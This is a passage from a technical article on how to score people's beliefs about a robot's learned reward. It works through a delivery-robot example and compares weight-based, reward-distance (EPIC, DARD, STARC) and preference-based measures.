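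The meaningfulness test can also accept too many statements. *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness* (Suppes, 2006) reviews a book by the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens, who pointed out that some structures permit no change at all, so every statement about them passes. The literal view treats a robot's weights this way, which makes "the mud weight is an odd number" as good a test question as "it prefers A to B". Narens also requires that a meaningful concept be definable from the basic concepts of the subject. Suppes and Zinnes had conceded in a footnote that their own condition may be necessary but not sufficient. A researcher can mark any statement that passes as correct or incorrect, but still has to judge whether it is worth asking about.

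### Why scale matters to a teacher

The best argument for the literal view is that two rewards can lead a robot to make the same choices but learn differently. Suppose the delivery robot keeps learning from comparisons and predicts the teacher's answers using the logistic model with β = 1. Its returns for A and B differ by 2, so it predicts that the teacher will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. With Ana's weights, the difference is 4 and the probability is 0.98.

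Now the teacher confirms that A is better. A robot that learns by gradient steps changes each weight by

learning rate × (1 − predicted probability of the teacher's answer) × difference in that feature.

*ENCORE* (2025) derives this kind of update for rewards that combine several safety ratings of a language model's answers, and notes that the loss is near zero when a prediction is correct and confident. For the delivery robot, the middle factor is 0.119 with the learned weights and 0.018 with the doubled ones, so the same label moves the learned weights about 6.6 times as much as the doubled ones.

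Corrections matter more to a teacher than confirmations. If the teacher says that B is better, the middle factor is 0.88 for the learned weights and 0.98 for the doubled ones, so the first steps are about the same size. But the doubled weights start with a gap of 4 instead of 2. Routes A and B differ by 4 metres of travel and 2 metres of mud, so with a learning rate of 0.01, each label shifts the gap by the middle factor times 0.01 × (4² + 2²) = 0.2. If the teacher repeats the correction, the learned weights rank B above A after 15 labels, and the doubled weights after 25. Ana would therefore plan ten lessons too many, even though she predicts every trip correctly.

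This shows that scale can matter, but not that a belief must match everything the robot stores. The weights (0, −1, +1) give A and B the same gap of 2 as the learned weights do, so each label changes both sets of weights by the same amounts, and both need 15 labels. A teacher who mistook these weights for the learned ones would still plan these lessons correctly.

The reward function alone doesn't determine the number of lessons either. If the robot counts dry and muddy metres separately, routes A and B differ by 6 dry metres and 2 muddy ones. Each label then shifts the gap by 0.4 times the middle factor, and 7 corrections are enough, although every route has the same return as before. To plan lessons, the teacher has to know what the robot has learned, how it represents its features, and how it learns.

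The scale of the weights also matters only in relation to β and the learning rate. If we double the weights and halve β, every predicted answer stays the same, and if we also quadruple the learning rate, so does the number of lessons. Suppes and Zinnes found a similar freedom in the comparison model. In one logistic form, we may add a constant to all the values but may not multiply them, while a form with an extra free parameter, which plays the same role as β, allows both. They saw no strict mathematical reason to prefer one form, though they thought an extra parameter needed a good psychological justification.

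Fixing the scale requires something with known units. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers cannot identify β without a calibration reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) describes the procedure, in which researchers show people a known reward function, ask for feedback based on it, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable.

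A fixed margin can serve the same purpose. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies comparison scores that subtract a margin from a reward gap and divide the result by a scale. Without margins, doubling both the rewards and the scale leaves every score unchanged. But if every margin is 0.5, the scale can be found by adding the scores for C against A and A against B, then subtracting the score for C against B. The reward gaps cancel, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, leaving −0.5 divided by the scale. The proof requires the margins to be in fixed units and not to cancel in the same calculation.

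For some learners, the scale of the weights makes no difference. The robot in Mirenzi and Admoni's study discards weights that contradict a label, and doubling the weights never changes whether they contradict one. The survey also describes a model in which people answer wrongly at a fixed rate, however large the gap in reward. Under that model, doubling the learned weights doesn't change the probability of any label.

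The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards can matter even when the overall scale does not. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that learn by policy gradient, which makes high-reward outputs more probable in small steps. It proves that learning is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly. A language model can learn faster from a much less accurate reward model. Experiments in the paper, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support this. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², but researchers commonly normalise rewards, which removes the effect of scale and leaves the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged.

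For example, reducing the delivery robot's weight for recharging from 2 to 1.01 gives route C a return of −9.99 but leaves the order as C, A, B. If the robot learns by policy gradient and currently takes A and C equally often, its learning signal in favour of C would be 100 times weaker. Dividing each reward function by the standard deviation of its three returns still leaves the signal about 76 times weaker. An observer who knows only the ranking could not tell how long the robot will take to settle on C.

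### Choosing the class by its use

Stevens proposed settling doubtful cases by asking how we can change a scale's values and "still have it serve all the functions previously fulfilled", so the permissible changes depend on what people use the scale for. Skalse and colleagues apply the same idea to learned rewards and call it ambiguity tolerance. They add that an algorithm may not find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. An observer of a robot that plans imperfectly has the same reason to learn which routes it ranks second and third.

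For the delivery robot, four uses lead to four classes.

| Use of the belief | Rewards that serve it equally well | A statement that the class fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next trip | Those with the same best route | "It will take route C" |
| Predict the trip if a route closes | Those that rank the routes alike | "It prefers A to B" |
| Predict trips on new streets | Those that differ only by scaling and shaping | "It will drive up to three extra metres to avoid one metre of mud" |
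| Plan corrections by gradient steps | Those with the same features and the same gaps between returns | "It will rank B above A after 15 labels" |

Ana's weights can be used to answer several questions, and they lead to the right answer about routes and the wrong one about lessons. The facts about the robot are the same in both cases. This answers the objection that the purpose view makes truth depend on who is asking, so that her single belief is both correct and incorrect.

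A harder objection is that people rarely have only one use for a belief. Someone who teaches a household robot also predicts what it will do and may later move it to another house. The researcher could use a class narrow enough for every purpose, but would then mark people down for details they had no way to learn and may never need. A separate score for each use is usually more informative, because a single strict score does not show whether a person would mispredict the robot or only misjudge how fast it learns.

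The researcher should state what the belief will be used for, identify the class of rewards that serve that use equally well, and score only what is the same throughout that class. To test whether people can predict trips, the researcher would ask Ana which routes the robot prefers or how far it would drive to avoid mud, and she would get full marks. To test whether people can plan lessons, the researcher would tell her the features, β and the learning rate, and ask how many corrections the robot needs. In either study, the researcher should not mark "mud costs 6" as right or wrong until someone has told Ana that a metre of travel costs this robot 1.

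## What happens when the score compares reward weights or whole reward functions?

If a robot's reward is linear, the most direct way to test what people know about it is to ask them for the weights. Researchers can avoid penalising Ana for her choice of scale by comparing only the order or the proportions of the weights. Both methods still depend on how the programmer wrote the reward. Researchers who compare learned rewards in simulation have developed distances between whole reward functions. These remove most of this dependence but are harder to apply to a person.

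### Marking the features people name

Sanneman and Shah propose two tests at the level of weights. In the free-response test, people describe how they think the robot makes decisions and how important each factor is relative to the others. The researcher turns the description into a set of features and pairwise comparisons, such as "the weight of A is greater than the weight of B". In feature sub-selection, people see a list of possible features, only some of which the robot uses. They select the ones they think are relevant and give them relative weights.

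The same formula marks both tests. If F_H and W_H are the person's features and comparisons, and F_R and W_R are the robot's, the score is

|(F_H ∪ W_H) ∩ (F_R ∪ W_R)| / |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∪ (F_R ∪ W_R)|.

This ratio, called intersection over union, is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The delivery robot's list has six items: three features and three comparisons. The robot's weights, from highest to lowest, are +2 for recharge stops, −1 for metres travelled and −3 for metres of mud. Cara's weights of +6, −1 and −2.5 are in the same order, so all six items match and she scores 1.0, as do Ana and Ben.

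However, the free-response question asks about importance, and many people would take a large penalty to be as important as a large bonus. Ranked by size, the robot's order is mud, recharge stops, metres travelled, while Cara's is recharge stops, mud, metres travelled. The two lists now share three features and two comparisons. Each has its own version of the third comparison, so there are seven different items in all. Cara scores 5/7, or 0.71, while Ana and Ben still score 1.0. Sanneman and Shah write the comparisons as w_A > w_B, which taken literally includes the signs, but their question about importance suggests comparing sizes. A researcher using this score has to choose between signed weights and sizes, and tell participants which.

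A wrong feature lowers the score more than a wrong comparison does. If Ana also selected "number of turns", which the robot ignores, she would add one wrong feature and three wrong comparisons, and her score would fall to 6/10. Someone who left out recharge stops but got the rest right would match three of the robot's six items and score 0.5.

The formula uses only the order of the weights, so it can also miss large errors. Cara expects the robot to drive up to six extra metres for a recharge stop, when it would drive only two. She misjudges this trade-off but still gets full marks if the comparison includes signs.

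### Comparing the proportions of the weights

To compare proportions, researchers divide each list of weights by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Every list then has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between two lists is

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖).

The cosine is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues call it "alignment" and report that earlier work on learning from people's choices focused on it. They use it to compare what a robot has learned with what its teacher wants, but the same formula can compare a belief with the learned reward.

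The robot's weights have a length of √14, or 3.74. Ana's are twice as long but have the same proportions, so her cosine is 1.00. Ben's cosine is 8.2/(3.74 × 2.24) = 0.98, and Cara's is 20.5/(3.74 × 6.58) = 0.83. These marks seem reasonable, since Ana loses nothing for doubling the weights and Cara loses something for her large error about recharging. But the marks change if the programmer writes the same reward differently.

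| How the programmer writes the robot's reward | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud in metres | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Mud in centimetres | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Mud in metres, with the progress bonus | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the robot's weight for mud is −0.03 per centimetre, and the observers' weights are converted in the same way. The observers' beliefs and the robot's routes are unchanged, but Cara's score rises from 0.83 to 0.96, almost level with Ben's. Ranked by the size of its weight, mud drops from the most important feature to the least. Suppose someone says in the free-response test that the robot cares most about mud, then recharging, then distance. If features are ranked by size, that answer scores 1.0 if the programmer measured mud in metres and 0.5 if in centimetres. Neither unit is the right one, because a metre of mud and a recharge stop are not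 amounts of the same thing.

In the third row, the robot's reward includes the bonus of 5 per metre of progress, a form of potential shaping that doesn't affect its choice of route. Its weights are now (−1, −3, +2, +5), and Ana's are (−2, −6, +4, 0) because she knows nothing about the bonus. Her cosine falls to 28/(6.24 × 7.48) = 0.60, although she still predicts every choice correctly. Her intersection over union is also 0.6, because she has six of the robot's ten items. With a bonus of 50 per metre, her cosine would be 0.07, and the robot would still take the same routes.

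Researchers have had similar doubts about scoring the robots themselves. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed the measures used to evaluate reward learning in human-robot interaction, most of which fall into two classes. They showed, through a worst-case analysis and several examples, that both classes can fail to indicate how good the robot's learned behaviour is.

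### Adjusting for units and idle features

The researcher can fix the problem with units by multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation across a chosen set of trajectories. Across routes A, B and C, the standard deviations are 2.16 metres of travel, 0.94 metres of mud and 0.47 recharge stops, so the robot's adjusted weights are −2.16, −2.83 and +0.94. Measuring mud in centimetres divides its weight by 100 but multiplies its standard deviation by 100, so the adjusted weight stays the same. With adjusted weights, the cosines are 1.00 for Ana, 0.95 for Ben and 0.89 for Cara in either unit.

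This also removes the progress bonus, because all three routes make six metres of progress and the feature's standard deviation is therefore zero. Ana's score then returns to 1.00.

However, a combination of features can be irrelevant even if each feature varies. The weights (+1, +1, 0) only add the same constant to every route's return, but their cosine with the robot's weights is −0.85, even after the adjustment.

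The researcher can deal with combinations by comparing the returns that the weights produce. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) includes this method among its baselines and calls it episode return correlation. The method computes the return of each trajectory in a set under both rewards, then correlates the two lists of returns. Adding a constant to every return or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the weights (+1, +1, 0) and Ana's weights both score 1.00.

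Cara scores 0.85 by this measure, but Ben scores −0.84. His weight for mud is only 1.4 away from the robot's, which looks like a modest error when comparing weights, but under his weights the short, muddy route has the highest return of the three.

A correlation over three routes depends heavily on which three they are. If the researcher adds a dry 30-metre detour, Ben and Cara both score 0.99, because everyone agrees that the detour is far worse than the other routes. That agreement hides their disagreement about routes the robot might really take. The researcher should therefore use mostly plausible trajectories and report the set with the score.

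The trajectories also need to start in the same place, because shaping adds different amounts to the returns of trips from different depots. Gleave and colleagues show that this can push the return correlation to either extreme. In a simulated task where a point moves along a line from random starting positions, they found a distance of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two equivalent rewards.

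### EPIC: removing shaping before the comparison

Gleave and colleagues' main proposal is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It compares the rewards of single transitions instead of complete trajectories, and it removes shaping from both rewards first. This step is called canonicalisation, because it replaces every reward that differs only by shaping with the same representative:

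C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a distribution the researcher chooses, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. The formula takes the reward for going from s to s′ and adds γ times the average reward for a step that starts in s′, where γ is the discount factor. It then subtracts the average reward for a step that starts in s and γ times the average over all steps. Raising the potential of s lowers both the original reward and the average that the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. A change in the potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.

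Suppose the delivery robot is on a straight road with three marked points, 2, 1 and 0 metres from the goal. Its reward is −1 per metre, with no discount. If each point is equally likely as the next state, including the point where the step starts, the average rewards for steps from the three points are −1, −0.67 and −1, and the overall average is −0.89. The canonical reward for driving from the 2-metre point to the 1-metre point is

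−1 + (−0.67) − (−1) − (−0.89) = 0.22.

With the progress bonus, the reward for this step rises from −1 to 4. The average for steps from the 2-metre point also rises from −1 to 4, while the average for the 1-metre point and the overall average stay the same. The canonical reward is therefore 4 − 0.67 − 4 + 0.89 = 0.22, as before.

EPIC then samples transitions from a coverage distribution and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards across the sample. Correlation ignores scale, so this step also normalises the rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC compares the reward functions' outputs rather than their weights, so the units of the features don't affect the distance. Ana's distance from the robot is 0 in all three rows of the cosine table.

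Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return a robot can lose by acting optimally on the wrong reward. If R is the reward used to judge the loss, the loss is at most

16K‖R‖₂ × D_EPIC / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward's values. K is large if the sample rarely includes transitions that the robot would make. The bound also applies in environments with different dynamics. In a small gridworld, for example, two rewards had the same best path when every move succeeded but different best paths when the agent could slip. Their EPIC distance was 0.27, so EPIC detected a difference that watching the agent in the first environment would have missed.

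The score still depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward for a simulated maze that matched the true one except at a distant "mirage", where it was higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the transitions came from random movement, less than 0.001 when they came from an expert, and 0.40 when they came from a mixture of the two. Agents trained on the mirage reward had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true one. A person with a similar mistaken belief would get a nearly perfect score unless the sample included the place where the belief was wrong.

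### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

In the road example, one of EPIC's averages includes a jump from the 2-metre point straight to the goal. If the robot moves only one metre at a time, it can never make this jump. The reward formula gives −2 for the jump, but a neural network that had never seen such a jump in training could give any value. If the network gave +7, the canonical reward for the ordinary step from 2 metres to 1 metre would change from 0.22 to −3.78.

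Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Now S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. The first two averages include only possible transitions, but the last one can still include impossible ones. For the step from 2 metres to 1 metre, S′ could be the 2-metre point and S″ the goal, so the last average would include the same jump from 2 metres to the goal as before.

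To test the idea, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was equivalent to the true one on possible transitions and random on impossible ones. In a simulated task of steering around bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. Despite the EPIC distance, agents trained on it performed at least as well as those trained on the true reward.

They found a similar problem with rewards learned from data. In a simulated robot arm task, agents averaged a return of 82 when trained on a reward learned by regression and 33 when trained on one learned from comparisons. EPIC put the worse reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the regression reward. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the other.

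The DARD distance can mostly reflect noise in the learned reward if time steps are so short that neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward. Unlike EPIC, DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay the same.

A researcher who scores people's beliefs about the reward has a similar reason to avoid impossible transitions. If the researcher asked someone how much the robot would value teleporting to the goal, that person would have to guess, and the researcher would learn little from the guess about what the person expects the robot to do.

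### STARC: linking distance to regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, turn the procedure into a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison metrics. Every member canonicalises both rewards, normalises them and measures the distance between the results. The canonicalisation has to remove redistribution over successor states as well as shaping. One method that does this is value-adjusted levelling:

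c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is the next state according to the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from state s if the robot follows some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. The result is how much better or worse the action is than following that policy from the start. Because the formula averages over possible outcomes, it gives the same result for the two ramp rewards, only one of which penalises slipping, as long as the robot slips 20% of the time. EPIC and DARD don't remove the difference between these two rewards.

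The second step divides the canonical reward by a norm, which is a measure of its size:

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).

If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, it stays zero. The last step measures the distance m(s(R₁), s(R₂)).

These steps are easy to follow if the delivery robot's choice of route is a single decision and the fixed policy picks a route at random. V is then the average return of the three routes, which is −10.33 for the robot. Subtracting it gives 0.33 for route A, −1.67 for B and 1.33 for C. The Euclidean length of this list is 2.16, and dividing by it gives normalised values of 0.15, −0.77 and 0.62. The table shows the results for all the observers, using Euclidean distance.

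| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Distance from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.15 | −0.77 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Ana | 0.15 | −0.77 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Ben | −0.57 | 0.79 | −0.23 | 1.92 |
| Cara | −0.29 | −0.51 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The largest possible distance is 2, so Ben's reward is almost the opposite of the robot's. He came first by the Euclidean distance between the original weights and a close second by cosine, but he is now last by a wide margin.

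### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance by whether it reflects worst-case regret. Suppose someone relies on reward R₂ and replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. If J₁ is the expected return under the reference reward R₁, the regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). This regret depends on the scale of R₁, so they compare it with the range of J₁, the difference between the best and worst expected returns any policy can achieve.

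A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that every replacement of this kind satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

A small distance then guarantees a small loss. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such replacement satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

A large distance then means a large loss is possible. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between two rewards if all policies are equally good under each of them.

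In the delivery example, the robot's returns range from −12 to −9. Under Cara's weights, route A has a return of −10, and so does a gamble with a 1/6 chance of route C and a 5/6 chance of route B. Someone relying on her weights would accept the gamble in place of A. Under the robot's own reward, the gamble's expected return is −11.5, so the replacement loses 1.5, which is half the range. Someone relying on Ben's weights would replace C with B and lose 3, the entire range. No replacement based on Ana's weights can lose anything. The STARC distances are 0.55 for Cara, 1.92 for Ben and 0 for Ana, which puts the observers in the same order as these losses.

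This is also why adding a 30-metre detour makes Ben look better. The range grows from 3 to 21, so his loss of 3 is only a seventh of the range, and his STARC distance falls to 0.16.

By these definitions, all STARC metrics are sound and complete, and EPIC is neither. EPIC has a regret bound, but it depends on ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even if the range of returns is small. Suppose the robot's reward and an observer's both include a penalty of 1,000 for jumping straight from the depot to the goal, which the robot can never do, but they rank the actual routes in opposite orders. The shared penalty dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0, even though someone relying on the observer's reward could choose the route that the robot's reward ranks lowest.

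EPIC is also not complete, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies in the same order. The two ramp rewards are an example as long as the probability of slipping stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens even with some pairs of rewards that agree on the ranking in every environment.

Part of this criticism comes from a difference in aims. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that can be computed without knowing the dynamics, and they point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If every action leads to the same random outcome, all policies have the same expected return, so no mistake about the reward causes regret. STARC's guarantees apply to one set of dynamics, so they suit a test of whether someone understands the robot in its current town. EPIC's sensitivity to the ramp rewards would be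 useful if the robot might get new tyres.

DARD uses the dynamics but is still not complete in every environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow each other in a fixed cycle and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy has a return of zero under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. They also note that nobody had proved an upper bound on regret for DARD.

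### How well the distances predict regret

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, but those factors can be large enough to matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues therefore compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards from random decision problems with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They calculated how well each measure correlated with the regret of acting optimally on the wrong reward.

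| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling and the L2 norm | 0.856 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling and the L1 norm | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonicalisation with L∞ norms | 0.052 |

The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the L1 norm adds up absolute values, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. The last row uses a weighted L∞ norm for normalising and an unweighted one for measuring the distance. Changing the norms worsened EPIC's results far more than the choice of canonicalisation did in the other rows, so a study that uses one of these distances needs to report its canonicalisation and both norms. Value-adjusted levelling did better than EPIC's canonicalisation with 40 of the 42 combinations of norms.

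Random rewards are a limited guide to people's beliefs, which probably have more in common with the robot's reward and contain more systematic errors. The problems were also small enough to compute the distances exactly. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distances from samples, and the estimates can be poor.

Skalse and colleagues tried this with Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a continuous range of positions and movements. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, 1.26 for a version with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward.

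The order is right, but the shaped version is equivalent to the true reward and should have had a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues think the error arises because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise in either direction increases the total. The exact opposite should have had a distance of 2, so the estimates covered less than half of the scale. If a researcher scored people this way, someone with a perfect belief could get 0.90, and a fixed pass mark would be meaningless.

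Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) address the shortage of samples in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They point out that a 10 × 10 gridworld has at least 10,000 possible transitions between squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more averages to the canonicalisation to cancel the remaining effects of shaping, using mostly transitions that the agent has made. If the sample covers these transitions well, SRRD's upper bound on the error from shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

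In simulations where agents could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC was hardly better than comparing the raw rewards, while SRRD came much closer to recognising equivalent rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test STARC. They object that STARC requires computing value functions, which can take about as much computation as learning a policy, and reward distances are meant to avoid that work.

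### Applying a reward distance to a person

Computing these distances requires two reward functions that can be evaluated on any transition in the sample. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider them particularly suitable for datasets that contain the true rewards. When researchers score a person's belief about a robot, they can compute the robot's reward directly, but they don't have a function for the belief.

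A researcher can get that function by asking people for it. If they give a weight for every feature of a linear reward, as Ana, Ben and Cara do, their answers define a complete reward. If someone doesn't mention recharging, the researcher has to decide whether that person thinks its weight is zero or has no opinion, and this decision affects the person's distance.

The alternative is to ask people which trajectories the robot prefers, or have them demonstrate what it would do, and fit a reward to their answers. Suppose someone knows the delivery robot's reward perfectly and correctly ranks C above A and A above B. Every reward that gives this order fits the answers equally well. Depending on which one the algorithm returns, the person's STARC distance could be anything from 0 to just under 0.70. Cara's distance was 0.55, so the error from the fit could be larger than her actual mistake.

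More informative questions reduce this ambiguity. Wilde and colleagues let people show how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another by moving a slider between −1 and 1. If people use the slider's full range, someone who knows the robot's reward would put it at 1 for C over B and at 1/3 for C over A. These answers reveal the relative gaps between the returns, as preferences between gambles would. They prove that, without noise, slider answers never leave a larger worst-case error than simple choices between the same trajectories. They developed the slider to teach robots what people want, so researchers testing beliefs would need to ask people how strongly the robot prefers one trajectory to another.

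Choosing the questions well can also help. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes robots that pick their next question according to how far apart the remaining candidate rewards are, using EPIC as one of the distances. Once all the candidates are equivalent, more questions don't help, so a test of beliefs could stop there too.

Even with unlimited answers, the fit depends on a model of how people's beliefs lead to their answers. Skalse and Abate note that most models assume people discount the future exponentially and are neutral about risk, while behavioural research suggests that many people do neither. If someone avoids risky routes when demonstrating what they think the robot would do, the algorithm may infer that they overestimate the robot's penalty for mud.

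Nyanhongo and colleagues fitted rewards to sets of trajectories, then identified which agent had produced each set by finding the most similar rewards. In a simulated drone battle, the choice of fitting method affected accuracy more than the choice of distance. Across the four distances they compared, identification was correct 90% to 94% of the time with one fitting method and 70% to 78% with another.

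Researchers can estimate this error before they test anyone by simulating respondents whose beliefs match the robot's reward exactly, giving them the same questions and fitting their answers in the same way. The simulated respondents' distances show how far from zero a perfect belief is likely to score. A participant whose distance falls within that range has shown no detectable error in belief.

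## What happens when the score compares preferences?

A researcher can score a person's answers directly, without fitting a reward to them. The researcher shows two trajectories, asks which one the robot would prefer, and calculates both returns under the learned reward. The robot "prefers" the trajectory with the higher return, so the answers are checked against an ordering of trajectories. Participants don't have to name a feature or give a weight, and the units of the features don't affect the order.

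Sanneman and Shah include this kind of question among their four tests. Participants see several trajectories and select the one that is best by the robot's reward, and their score is

number of correct answers / number of questions.

They classify it as a test of how well people understand the robot's policy. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) later found that this understanding is a separate component from knowing the features and weights. The three delivery routes make three pairs.

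| Pair | Robot | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | B | A |
| A or C | C | C | C | C |
| B or C | C | C | B | C |
| Share correct | | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The share of correct answers has no rule for ties. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a rank correlation that does, Kendall's tau-b, and call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

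σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's answers. The coefficient excludes pairs that tie in both. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

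If there are no ties, the score equals twice the share of correct answers, minus one. Ana and Cara score 1, and Ben scores (1 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33.

When ties are allowed, participants can score higher by answering "no preference" than by guessing. Someone who correctly says that the robot prefers C to A but answers "no preference" for the other two pairs scores 1/√(1 × 3) = 0.58, whereas guessing on those two pairs would give them 0.33 on average. Someone who answers "no preference" every time has no score, because the denominator is zero. Participants need separate buttons for "the robot values them equally" and "I don't know", because only the first is a claim about the robot.

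Muslimani and colleagues built the coefficient to help people choose a reward function. In their study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between two rewards at a time for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. They also saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, which the chosen reward was supposed to match. Without the coefficient, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when they also saw a plot of where the rankings differed. Average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient, and to 1.83 with the plot added.

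The researchers used a formula as the domain expert, ranking the trajectories by how long the agent went without hunger. They judged the trained agents by the same measure, so a high coefficient was a strong hint about the right choice.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and labelled pairs of trajectories by hand. Five participants saw the returns that their weights gave to 15 of these pairs, and six saw the coefficient as well. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts with the coefficient and 20% without it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain. Workload was about 30% lower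 with the coefficient.

Both studies tested reward design rather than beliefs about a robot, and no participant had to predict what a robot would prefer. In the first study, 91% of participants said that the coefficient improved their understanding of the reward functions, but the researchers did not test whether it had.

### Predicting the robot's preferences

Those studies tested the learned reward against the person's preferences. To score a belief, the researcher reverses the roles. The learned reward supplies the correct order, and the person tries to predict it. The arithmetic stays the same because the formula treats the two orders alike.

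The wording of the question matters more after the reversal. Suppose the teacher from the delivery example, whose intended weights are (−1, −3, 0), knows exactly what the robot has learned. When asked what the robot would prefer, the teacher ranks the routes C, A, B and scores 1. If the teacher thinks the question is about which route is better, they rank them A, C, B and score 0.33. Asking "Which of these two routes would the robot take?" makes this misreading less likely.

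The reversal also removes some noise from the reference, because a learned reward gives a single answer for every pair being compared. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), ten people who knew the racing game compared pairs of simulated drivers and agreed with each other 79% of the time. If the reference is one person's taste, disagreement like this makes a perfect score hard to interpret.

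One person's predictions can still contradict each other. Someone might predict that the robot prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. No reward function produces this cycle of preferences, but two of the three answers are right, so the score is 0.33. Ben scores lower, even though his answers all follow from one coherent belief. Muslimani and colleagues assume that the human ranking contains no cycles, so a researcher who uses their formula should check for cycles and report them separately.

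### Comparing trips with different starting points

Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as the two options in each pair have the same start-state distribution, because shaping then changes both expected returns by the same amount. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for trajectory distributions, which assign a probability to each possible trajectory (a single trajectory is a special case). If the start-state distributions differ, a high enough potential in the states where the preferred option is more likely to start will always reverse the preference.

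Suppose the delivery company opens a second depot 10 metres from the goal, and a dry 13-metre route connects this depot to the goal. The progress bonus adds 50 to every trip from the new depot and 30 to every trip from the old one.

| Trip | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Route C from the old depot | −9 | 21 |
| 13-metre route from the new depot | −13 | 37 |

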